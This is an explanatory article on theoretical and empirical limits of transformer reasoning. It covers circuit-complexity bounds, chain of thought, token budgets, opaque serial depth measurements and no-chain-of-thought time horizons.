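# Claims that language models cannot reason past a certain depth: limits of one forward pass, of token budgets, and in principle

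## What a ceiling claim says and what it leaves open

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Researchers have long argued about how far such a model can reason when each step depends on the result of the one before, and many have proposed a limit. A ceiling claim states that some kind of system cannot solve a family of problems beyond a certain size or number of dependent steps. Some ceiling claims are mathematical theorems. Others are reports that a particular model failed a particular test, or forecasts of what future models will fail to do. Many of the forecasts turned out wrong. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how a model arrives at an answer, because the disputed limits arise at different points in that process.

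### How a language model produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes in detail. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. These lists go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted mix of the information at that position and the earlier ones, and a small network transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token.

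Within a layer, the model processes all positions at the same time, but each layer needs the output of the layer below it. A longer prompt therefore makes the pass wider but not deeper. A model with 80 layers applies 80 layers in a row whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. In a single pass, the number of layers fixes the serial depth.

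To write more than one token, the model runs again on the prompt plus the token it has just written. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, put this loop into symbols. Let x be the prompt, let f be the function that a forward pass computes from a text to its next token, and let the dot stand for joining two pieces of text. Then

f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

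Each forward pass adds one token to the text, and the next pass reads the prompt and all the tokens written so far. Within a single pass, a result computed in the top layer cannot return to the bottom layer. Once the model writes that result as a token, the next pass reads it at the bottom layer and can build on it. A model that writes down its intermediate results can therefore chain the serial steps of many passes.

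A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and then reads back. Developers now train reasoning models to write long ones, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives their usual length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which the user does not see in raw form.

The context window and the output cap both limit this writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. The output cap is the most that the model may write in one response, and a tester can set it lower than the developer does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with up to 922,000 for the prompt and up to 128,000 for the output. Hidden reasoning counts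 towards both limits. If a model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, the user may get no visible answer, so OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting. If a tester sets a cap of 300 tokens and marks an empty reply as wrong, the result mostly reflects the cap rather than the model's ability to reason.

The window's exact size is also only a rough guide to how much a model can handle. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills up, but it offers a service that summarizes the earlier parts of a conversation so that work can continue beyond the window. Developers let users choose how hard a model works on a question. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has five settings, from "low" to "max". Inference compute is all the computation that goes into answering, including longer reasoning and repeated attempts. Readers cannot tell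 from a model's name alone how much inference compute went into a given answer.

### The five parts of a claim

A fully stated ceiling claim specifies a system, a family of problems, a measure of problem size n, the resources allowed, and how strong the "cannot" is. Authors often leave one or two of these unstated.

Merrill and Sabharwal give a fairly complete example of a ceiling claim when they summarise earlier theory. They write that standard transformers that answer immediately after reading their input, "even with ideal parameters, cannot perfectly solve many sequential reasoning problems at scale". The claim is about the standard transformer design, not a particular product. The problem families include simulating simple machines that step from state to state, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Problem size is measured by the length of the input, and the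 model is allowed no written steps before it answers. The claim's strength comes from "even with ideal parameters", which means that no choice of the model's weights, its internal numbers, would overcome the limit.

The family of problems needs careful definition, because a loose description lets in easy cases. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, audited a video benchmark that asks models to follow a hidden ball while someone shuffles cups. In some clips the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, so a single frame could reveal the answer. After removing these clips and those without any shuffling, Liu and Lee had 107 questions left from the original 189 clips. The meaning of a claim about "the shell game" therefore depends on whether it refers to the full set or the filtered one.

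Problem size can also mislead, because n counts different things in different tasks. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, n usually counts the discs, and the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Going from eight discs to nine raises the number of moves from 255 to 511. In a task where n counts the steps themselves, the same increase adds one step.

The resource allowance is everything the system gets in the test: tokens, attempts, tools, memory and turns of conversation. A ceiling claim should state it because changing the allowance can change the test result even if the model stays the same.

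That leaves the word "cannot", which has at least four meanings in this literature.

| Meaning | What would establish it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Did not, in this test | The record of the runs | An error in the test or the scoring |
| Cannot as trained | An analysis of the weights, or exhaustive testing; many varied attempts make it plausible | Reliable success by the same model under the same allowance |
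| Cannot for any weights | A proof about the design | A flaw in the proof, or a false assumption behind it |
| No machine can | A proof about the problem itself | A flaw in the proof, or a false assumption behind it |

With size and allowance held fixed, each meaning in the table implies the ones above it and none of the ones below. A model may fail even though good weights exist for its design, because training did not find them. A design's expressivity is what it can compute for some setting of its weights, and its learnability is whether a training method finds such a setting. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves what certain networks can express and tests what they learn in separate experiments. Everyday wording does not make this distinction. Shortly after the sentence about ideal parameters, Merrill and Sabharwal write that ChatGPT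 and GPT-4 "cannot" solve such problems either, but the evidence for this is a set of tests on those two products. Both statements may be true, but a reader who takes "cannot" to mean the same thing in both will think the tests proved more than they did.

### Five cups and four allowances

For example, suppose five cups labeled A to E stand in a row. The model reads a list of n instructions, each of which swaps the cups at two positions, and must then give the final order. If the instructions swap positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, the row goes from ABCDE to CBADE, then to CBEDA, and finally to CDEBA. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so a random guess has a 1 in 120 chance of being right.

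Unlike the distinctive cups in the videos, the labels here don't reveal the answer, because the text never shows the row after the swaps begin. The order of the swaps also matters. If the first two swaps were reversed, the row after them would be EBADC instead of CBEDA. A list of numbers, by contrast, has the same total in any order. *Tasklets* (2026), a benchmark for comparing model designs, includes both kinds of task: a running sum of which the model keeps only the last digit, and a sequence of 128 rearrangements of five items.

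Theorists also like the cup problem because limits on it carry over to less artificial tasks. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that a large class of other tasks can be translated into the cup problem with five or more objects, including evaluating logical formulas and simulating simple machines. Merrill and colleagues show how to encode the cup problem in chess moves, and sketch how to do the same in computer code and in stories where people trade possessions.

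Suppose first that the model must answer immediately and may write only the final order. All the tracking then has to happen inside the forward passes that produce the answer. There can still be more than one pass, because five letters can take several tokens and each token takes a pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own experiments, where a short output cap only approximates a single pass. A stricter tester could ask which cup is in position 1 and accept one letter.

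A second allowance lets the model write out each step. It records the new order after every swap, so each line depends only on the previous line and one instruction. The output grows in proportion to n, but the work per line stays the same. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) trains models on worked solutions in this format and in a shorter one that omits the full order.

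Suppose the model can write as before, but only up to 1,000 tokens. If each swap takes a ten-token line, the model runs out of tokens after 100 swaps, so it cannot finish a list of 101 in this format however well it tracks the cups. This ceiling depends on both the token limit and the format. It would rise to 200 swaps with a notation that takes five tokens per line, and might also do so with a model that can work out two swaps at a time without writing out the first.

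Lastly, the model may write and run a program. A few lines of code are enough for any n, and if the list of swaps is in a file, the model never has to copy it. But this tests a model with a computer, so success would not show whether the model could have tracked the cups alone.

One limit holds under all four, and it is a "cannot" of the fourth kind. No procedure, human or mechanical, can guarantee the right order without learning every swap, because changing a single swap always changes the result.

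### The order of "every" and "some"

Many ceiling claims that look alike differ in where they place the words "every" and "some". Take the cups with an immediate answer. The best-known theorem in this area, which rests on an unproven but widely held conjecture about circuits, has this form:

For every fixed-depth model M there is an n at which M fails (∀M ∃n).

Here n comes after M, so it may depend on M. It could be 12 for one model and 12 million for another, and the theorem doesn't give its value for either. "Fails" is also a weak word here, because a model fails at n if it gets even one list of n swaps wrong. With five cups there are ten possible swaps, so there are 10ⁿ such lists.

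Reversing the order of the quantifiers gives the much stronger claim that there is a single n at which every fixed-depth model fails (∃n ∀M). For the cups, this is false. Li and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer can handle n steps if its depth grows with the logarithm of n. The layers can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes three rounds for 8 swaps and ten for 1,024. So for any given n, a deep enough model exists. The theorem rules out only a single fixed-depth model that works for every n.

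A typical test result, by contrast, is that one model failed at n = 8 with 64,000 tokens. Researchers at Apple set off a long dispute with claims of roughly this form about puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Such a result covers only one model, one problem size and one token budget, and leaves open what would happen with twice the tokens or with next year's model. The theorem is about models that write no reasoning, whereas this model could write a great deal, so its failure is neither evidence for the theorem nor explained by it.

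A forecast usually has a third form, such as "no language model will solve this problem at size 20." It fixes n and covers every model, including those that nobody has trained yet, so a single success would refute it. The theorem is much harder to refute, since it is consistent with a model that gets every list right up to n = 1,000. It also concerns an idealised model. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the theory lets a transformer read inputs of any length, whereas a real one has a fixed context window, so the n at which a given product must fail may be too large for the product to read. Neither the theorem nor the test report gives much support to a forecast of this form, though both can seem to.

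### One explanation and its rivals

Many of these predictions failed, perhaps because people mistook a limit on one forward pass, or on what a model could write within some budget, for a limit on what language models can do at all. When developers then let models write longer chains of thought or gave them tools, the models reasoned past the supposed ceiling, although the original theorem or test result was still correct.

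That is a hypothesis, and there are other possible explanations. The forecasters may have understood the limits but misjudged how fast training would improve. Some of the tests may have been faulty and scored correct work as wrong. Some of the disagreement may also be about what "reasoning" means. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that the standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what transformers compute, and someone who holds that view can accept every test score and still deny that the model reasoned. There is also selection bias, because people enjoy retelling failed predictions and rarely mention the ones that held.

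The wording of a failed prediction can help show whether the forecaster confused one limit with another or misjudged progress. If the forecaster specified the system, its size and its token budget, and a later model succeeded on exactly those terms, confusion between limits cannot explain the error, and misjudged progress is more likely. If the forecaster left the token budget open and a model succeeded only by writing thousands of tokens, the error is consistent with confusion between limits. Even then it is hard to be sure, because someone who wrote "language models cannot do this" when models gave only short answers may have been thinking only of the models they could try.

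## What one forward pass can compute

The number of layers fixes the serial depth of a forward pass, so a model that must answer in one pass should run out of rounds of computation once a problem gets large enough. This claim has strong mathematical support. Its proof compares transformers with Boolean circuits, whose computational power complexity theorists have studied for decades.

### From layers to circuits

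A Boolean circuit is a network of gates. Each gate applies a simple rule to some bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study circuit families, which contain one circuit for every length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n.

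TC0 is the class of problems that families of threshold-gate circuits can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. Constant depth means the depth stays the same however long the input gets. Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k (or at most k) of its inputs are 1, so a single gate can take a majority vote among any number of bits. A constant-depth circuit of these gates can add up a whole list of numbers.

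Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers recognises only languages in TC0 if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than log n. A language here is a set of texts, and a model recognises it if it outputs "yes" for exactly those texts. The cup problem fits this format when posed as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does cup A end up in position 1?"

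The condition on precision keeps the idealised model realistic. About log₂ n bits are enough to write down any position in a text of n tokens, so the model can still point from one token to another, but it can't store the whole text in one number. Earlier theorists had allowed infinite precision and found that transformers could then carry out any computation. Real models use a fixed number of bits, such as 16 or 32, which is a stricter condition once the text is long enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer with fixed precision is limited to AC0, a class without threshold gates whose circuits can't take a majority vote of n bits. For a text of a million tokens, though, log₂ n is only about 20, so precision of log n bits is a fair description of current models.

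The proof builds a circuit that imitates the transformer, using two facts. First, a circuit of depth 3 can compute any function of O(log n) bits. Those bits can take only polynomially many values, so the circuit can work as a lookup table, with one AND gate for each possible input and an OR gate for each bit of the answer. Second, threshold circuits can add n O(log n)-bit numbers, with rounding, in some constant depth d⊕.

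One layer of the transformer then becomes five stages of circuit:

1. For each pair of positions, compute how much attention one pays to the other (depth 3).
2. Add up these scores (depth d⊕).
3. Weight the content of each position by its share of the total (depth 3).
4. Add up the weighted contents (depth d⊕).
5. Apply the small network that finishes the layer (depth 3).

The circuit does this for all positions at the same time, so a longer text needs more gates but no more depth. Encoding the tokens at the start takes depth 3, and each layer adds 9 + 2d⊕, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)L. This depth doesn't depend on the text length n, so the circuit is in TC0.

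Earlier versions of the argument were weaker because they allowed unrelated circuits for different input lengths. Such circuits can solve problems that no algorithm can, because each circuit can have the right answer for its length built in. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that one simple procedure, using very little memory, can generate all the circuits that imitate a given transformer. This lets them compare transformers directly with ordinary algorithms.

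The lookup table works for any function, so the proof doesn't depend on the values of the weights. More data, better training or a different attention formula can't get around the bound. The proof does assume that the transformer processes all positions in parallel, which also makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore speculated that any architecture as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits.

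They also note that the theorem applies only when n is large enough and only to exact solutions, and that it does not cover models that read back their own output.

### Why five cups are probably too many

To apply the theorem to the cups, we need to know whether the cup problem is in TC0. The problem is in NC1, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when every gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows in proportion to log n. A circuit can solve it within these limits by merging the swaps in pairs over about log₂ n rounds, as a deep enough transformer can. Each merger combines two rearrangements of five cups, which takes a small circuit of fixed size.

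The complexity theorist David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five items is also complete for NC1, so a very simple translation turns any problem in NC1 into a cup problem. If constant-depth threshold circuits could track the cups for every n, they could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. So unless TC0 = NC1, every transformer with a fixed number of layers fails to track the cups at some n.

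With four cups or fewer, the possible rearrangements have a simpler algebraic structure than with five or more, and constant-depth threshold circuits can track them for every n. If any number of cups puts the problem beyond TC0, five is enough.

Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody is close to proving it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still open whether TC0 contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, a far larger class than NC1. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, the theorem about transformers would still be true, but it would no longer imply anything about the cups.

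Giving the model blank tokens to process before it answers doesn't remove this limit. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blank tokens can solve every problem in TC0 and no others. Each blank token adds a position where the model can compute in parallel with the others, but it adds no layers. Later experiments with filler tokens show that real models can still benefit from the extra positions.

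Repeating layers does help. The same paper proves that a padded transformer that repeats a block of layers on the order of (log n)ᵈ times solves exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class for threshold circuits whose depth grows at that rate. On the order of log n repetitions are enough for every problem in NC1, including the cups. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that results of this kind hold under many changes to how theorists model a transformer, and that the choices that matter are precision and depth.

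### A bound that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on any unproven statement about circuits. Their problem asks the model to apply L functions one after another. The prompt lists the functions as tables, followed by a query with parts w₁ to w_L. The model has to look up

i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), and so on up to i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L−1}).

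The tables appear in reverse order, with the last function first and the query at the end. In a decoder-only transformer, the design behind all the best-known chatbots, each position can use information only from earlier positions. The positions that hold the table for f₁ could use the table for f₂ to prepare some results, but the correct entry also depends on w₂, which comes later in the prompt. Each step needs a part of the query that is not available at the tables' positions, so steps cannot be merged in pairs.

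The exact statement involves the number of attention heads H, the dimension d of each head and the precision p in bits. For L up to roughly log log n, a decoder-only transformer with L layers can't solve the problem with L functions whenever

H·d·p ≤ n^(1/16ᴸ),

where n is the length of the prompt. With one more layer, a transformer whose H·d·p grows only as a power of log n can solve it. One extra layer thus makes the difference between a model that must be very wide and one that can be narrow.

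This is a stronger proof than the argument about the cups, but it applies only to absurdly long prompts. For a model with 64 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, H·d·p is 131,072, or 2¹⁷. With one layer, the condition holds only if the prompt has at least 2²⁷² tokens, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. With two layers, the prompt needs at least 2⁴³⁵² tokens, so the theorem has no practical consequence for a model with dozens of layers.

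The bound also doesn't carry over to the cups. In the problem of Chen and colleagues, the tables get larger with the prompt while the number of steps stays at L, whereas in the cup problem the number of steps grows and each step is small, with at most 120 possible orders to track. The bound also depends on the masking, since an encoder, an older type of transformer in which every position can draw on every other, needs only on the order of log L layers for Chen and colleagues' problem. How much a given number of layers can do therefore depends on whether the steps can be merged, not just on how many there are.

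### Why there is no number for a real model

Merging swaps in pairs works for the cups. Suppose each round of merging takes three layers. A 60-layer model would then have room for 20 rounds, enough to track 2²⁰ swaps, about a million, without writing anything down. It would also have to be wide enough and have learned the method in training.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out such a construction in detail and proved that a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to log n can recognise any regular language. A regular language is a set of texts that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading one symbol at a time. The cup problem is of this kind, with one state for each of the 120 possible orders. Earlier constructions needed different weights for each input length and left out standard parts of the transformer. The new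 one uses a single set of weights and handles longer inputs by repeating the same block of layers more times.

Much of the difficulty is in organising the merging. In every round, each position must compute which group of symbols it belongs to and where the neighbouring group is, which requires division. The paper proves that seven layers are enough for this division, giving the quotient and remainder of small whole numbers.

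From these results Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for regular languages on texts of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for texts of up to about 440,000. For deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, 80 layers suffice for 2.1 billion points. The two text lengths fit a cost of four layers for each doubling of the length, plus five layers in total. The paper's general theorem, which insists on reusing the same block, has eight layers in the block and nine at the end. The cost per doubling has a huge effect on the result, as the case of 60 layers shows:

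| Cost of merging in pairs | Swaps that 60 layers could track |
|---|---|
| 3 layers per doubling (assumed) | about 1,000,000 |
| 4 layers per doubling, plus 5 | about 14,000 |
| 8 layers per doubling, plus 9 | about 80 |

The table treats each swap as one symbol, but in real text a swap usually takes several tokens. More importantly, each figure is only a length up to which one particular method is guaranteed to work with suitable weights. A better method might handle more swaps, for instance by merging four neighbours at a time instead of two in a wide model. A trained model may also fall far short of all three figures, because training isn't guaranteed to find the method. The theory therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a particular product will do with 50 swaps.

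There is some evidence that the required depth also matters in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to recognise hard regular languages and found that the depth needed for successful training grew with log n, roughly as the theory predicts. Making the model wider instead was far less efficient. In theory, the width would have to grow faster than any power of n. But these models were trained for the task, whereas a chatbot's training, mostly on ordinary text, may never have required it to learn to merge swaps.

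The TC0 theorem thus gives reason to expect only that a model that answers immediately will eventually fail as the list grows. Finding the list length at which it fails requires testing the model.

### Measuring the depth of actual models

The number of layers is a rough measure of how much serial work a forward pass can do. A layer with attention takes more consecutive operations than a single matrix multiplication, and new designs make it unclear what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a more exact measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through an intermediate step that people can interpret, such as a written token. In an ordinary transformer, every pass ends in a readable token, so the opaque serial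 depth is the depth of one pass.

They measure it by the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network. Its gates work on numbers rather than bits. A gate may add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller one, or apply a suitably smooth function to a single number. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the model's parameter count, because otherwise a gigantic lookup table would make every network look shallow. Nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large model, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the depth, and the network's own sequence of operations is one such circuit.

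Adding a list of numbers takes several steps because each gate adds only two numbers. Four numbers take two steps, and 1,024 take ten. A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a total depth of 9. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers, and applies a function, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3.

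For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand:

| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length affects depth even less. For the 1B model, the bound on depth is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so making the text 32 times as long raises the bound by only 40.

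Most of Gemma 3 27B's depth of 11,662 comes from adding up long lists of products inside matrix multiplications, and a step that a person would recognise as one inference may take up several layers. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the model can think through 11,662 steps of a problem in one pass. These depth figures are useful for comparing models and for noticing when a new design is far deeper than earlier ones.

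The choice of gates also affects the result. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a version that lets a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values and caps the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. Under these rules, a gate can process several 16-bit numbers at once or do two operations in one step, and the bound for Gemma 3 1B falls to 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's figure for the same model. Figures from the two papers therefore can't be compared with each other.

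They also give a rule of thumb for standard transformers, with L layers, internal width d and text length S:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text length of 131,072 comes to 80 × 86, or 6,880. Doubling the layers doubles this number, while doubling the width adds only 320. For ordinary transformers, then, depth in this sense mostly follows the number of layers.

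By this measure, the depth of a forward pass has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight chain-of-thought model above 17,000. Across these models, depth grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep dividing it between model size and data as before, depth would grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. This projection relies on several trends and could easily be off, but the rate is far below the growth in compute.

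Some of the measured depth is also irrelevant to reasoning. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high partly because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalisation procedures, which add about 100 each to the depth. Each procedure works on 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues regard counting these procedures as a flaw in their definition, because they can't do any reasoning.

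For closed models, outsiders depend on what the developer discloses. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, from 2023. They think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

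How much doubling the depth helps depends on the problem. If a model can merge steps in pairs, doubling the layers squares the number of steps it can handle, so the assumed 60-layer model would go from 2²⁰ swaps to 2⁴⁰ with 120 layers. If every step needs its own layer, doubling the layers only doubles the number of steps. Pachocki's statement makes it unlikely that a vastly deeper forward pass explains the progress since GPT-4, but added depth could still have produced large gains on particular problems.

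### Models that pass hidden states forward

All of these limits depend on the assumption that a model carries only text from one pass to the next. The software also stores results from earlier tokens to save time, but a model could recompute them from the text. Several newer designs carry more than text between passes or change the number of layers during use, so their limits are different.

A looped transformer repeats some of its layers before it produces a token. If it runs the whole stack k times, its serial depth is k times as large. A fixed number of loops keeps the model within TC0, because a stack of 20 layers that runs four times is equivalent to a transformer with 80 layers. The model can go beyond TC0 only if the number of loops grows with the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction solves the cup problem at every length with a number of loops proportional to log n.

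In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal numbers back into the bottom layer without turning them into words. One well-known example, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), uses the final hidden state as the input for the next step. Sheffield and colleagues count a Coconut model that takes 1,000 such steps as having 1,000 times the opaque depth of a single pass. Such a model can do a great deal of serial work before it answers, without writing any reasoning. A limit on what it can answer without written reasoning would therefore no longer be a limit on one forward pass.

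In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) describe a computation as a graph of small operations, some of which need the results of others. A looped or latent model can process all operations at the same level of the graph in one round, so it needs as many rounds as the graph has levels. With on the order of (log n)ᵏ rounds, it can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, whereas a model that writes the same number of tokens can solve only problems in the next class down, TCᵏ⁻¹. This comparison counts rounds and ignores most of the computing resources used. It also allows a different model for each input length, with width that grows polynomially, so it doesn't imply that latent models will do better in practice.

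A hidden state that moves from token to token doesn't always add much depth, however. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, normally updates its state one token at a time. But a parallel method can compute exactly the same result with an overhead that grows only with log n, so Sheffield and colleagues count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. As with the cups, the added depth depends on whether the updates are simple enough to merge.

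The count can depend greatly on what one regards as readable, as it does for Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma. This model writes a whole block of text at once, starting from random tokens and revising all of them over as many as 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the likely tokens. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated an upper bound on its opaque serial depth of 608,016 if these blends count as hidden, and 23,571 if they count as readable. These are 28.6 and 1.1 times the bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model on which DiffusionGemma is based.

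The first figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would cut the depth to about a third. Readability matters little for a ceiling claim. Under either count, the model can run up to 48 passes in sequence before its text is final, and a theorem about a single pass doesn't cover the whole process.

DiffusionGemma may not use the extra passes for long chains of reasoning. When Engels and colleagues restricted each blend to its eight most likely tokens, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They also found that most of the tokens the model gave a probability above 3 percent between steps were the same as, or similar to, the words that ended up at or near that position. This suggests that the model spends many of its passes refining a draft.

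## How well models answer without written reasoning

Testers use a no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) test to measure how much a trained model can work out before it writes anything. They switch off the model's reasoning mode and show it example questions paired with answers that show no reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) also began the model's reply with "Answer:" where the developer allowed it, which left no room for written reasoning before the answer.

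Without written reasoning, models fail at some simple tasks. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of digits and asked whether one digit occurred an even or an odd number of times. Models that answered directly did little better than a coin flip. Xu and colleagues also trained small probes to read the eventual answer from a model's hidden states while it was writing out its reasoning. The probes were right about half the time until the model had counted the last digit, and then more than 90% of the time, so there was no sign that the model had computed the answer before it finished counting.

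The poor direct answers on this task more likely reflect what these models learned in training than limits on what transformers can express. Xu and colleagues connect the answers to those limits, but constant-depth threshold circuits can tell odd from even, so the TC0 theorem doesn't rule out a transformer that does the same.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Comparing models across many kinds of task requires a common scale of difficulty. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, uses the time a person needs to solve each question with a calculator, pencil and paper. Their team extended earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas.

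For each model they estimated a 50% time horizon, the human solving time at which the model gets half the questions right. They fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the success rates, with human time on a logarithmic scale. If t is the human time, h the horizon and b the steepness of the curve, the probability of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 1/2. If h is three minutes and b is 1, the model solves 80% of the questions that take a person 45 seconds and 20% of those that take 12 minutes, so it can still solve some questions beyond its three-minute horizon.

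GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. The interval comes from resampling the benchmarks, questions and runs 10,000 times and allowing for errors in the human times. Those errors could be large, because for many benchmarks nobody had timed people. Ward and colleagues ran small trials for some of these and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the times for the rest. The doubling time stayed roughly the same when they used only questions with measured human times, so Claude's estimates probably didn't create the trend.

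They also measured difficulty without using human times. OpenAI's o3-mini, an earlier reasoning model, tried every question eight times, and the question's difficulty was the number of tokens in the shortest successful chain of thought. By this measure, GPT-5.5 reached 50% success at about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). So GPT-5.5 could often immediately answer questions that took o3-mini at least 1,500 forward passes. That doesn't mean GPT-5.5 fits 1,500 dependent steps into one pass, because much of a chain of thought is wording, repetition and checking, and a larger model may recall something that a smaller one has to derive.

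### The gap to models that may reason

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, popularized time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred software tasks and measures each task's difficulty by the time human experts need to complete it. The models work as agents, so they can write out their reasoning, run code and continue over many turns. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs most models about eight times on each task and fits the same kind of logistic curve.

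These horizons have grown much faster than the no-CoT ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon grew 180-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, in just under three years. At one doubling every 373 days, the no-CoT horizon would have grown about sevenfold in the same period.

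Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning in a single pass. This is plausible, but the comparison behind it is rough. METR's tasks are all about software, while the no-CoT benchmarks cover many subjects. METR's agents also benefit from using tools and from noticing errors and trying again, so written reasoning can't account for the whole difference. The interval for the no-CoT doubling time, 167 to 691 days, includes the 182 days that Ward and colleagues give as METR's doubling time. The token-based interval doesn't include it, but leaves out uncertainty in the token counts.

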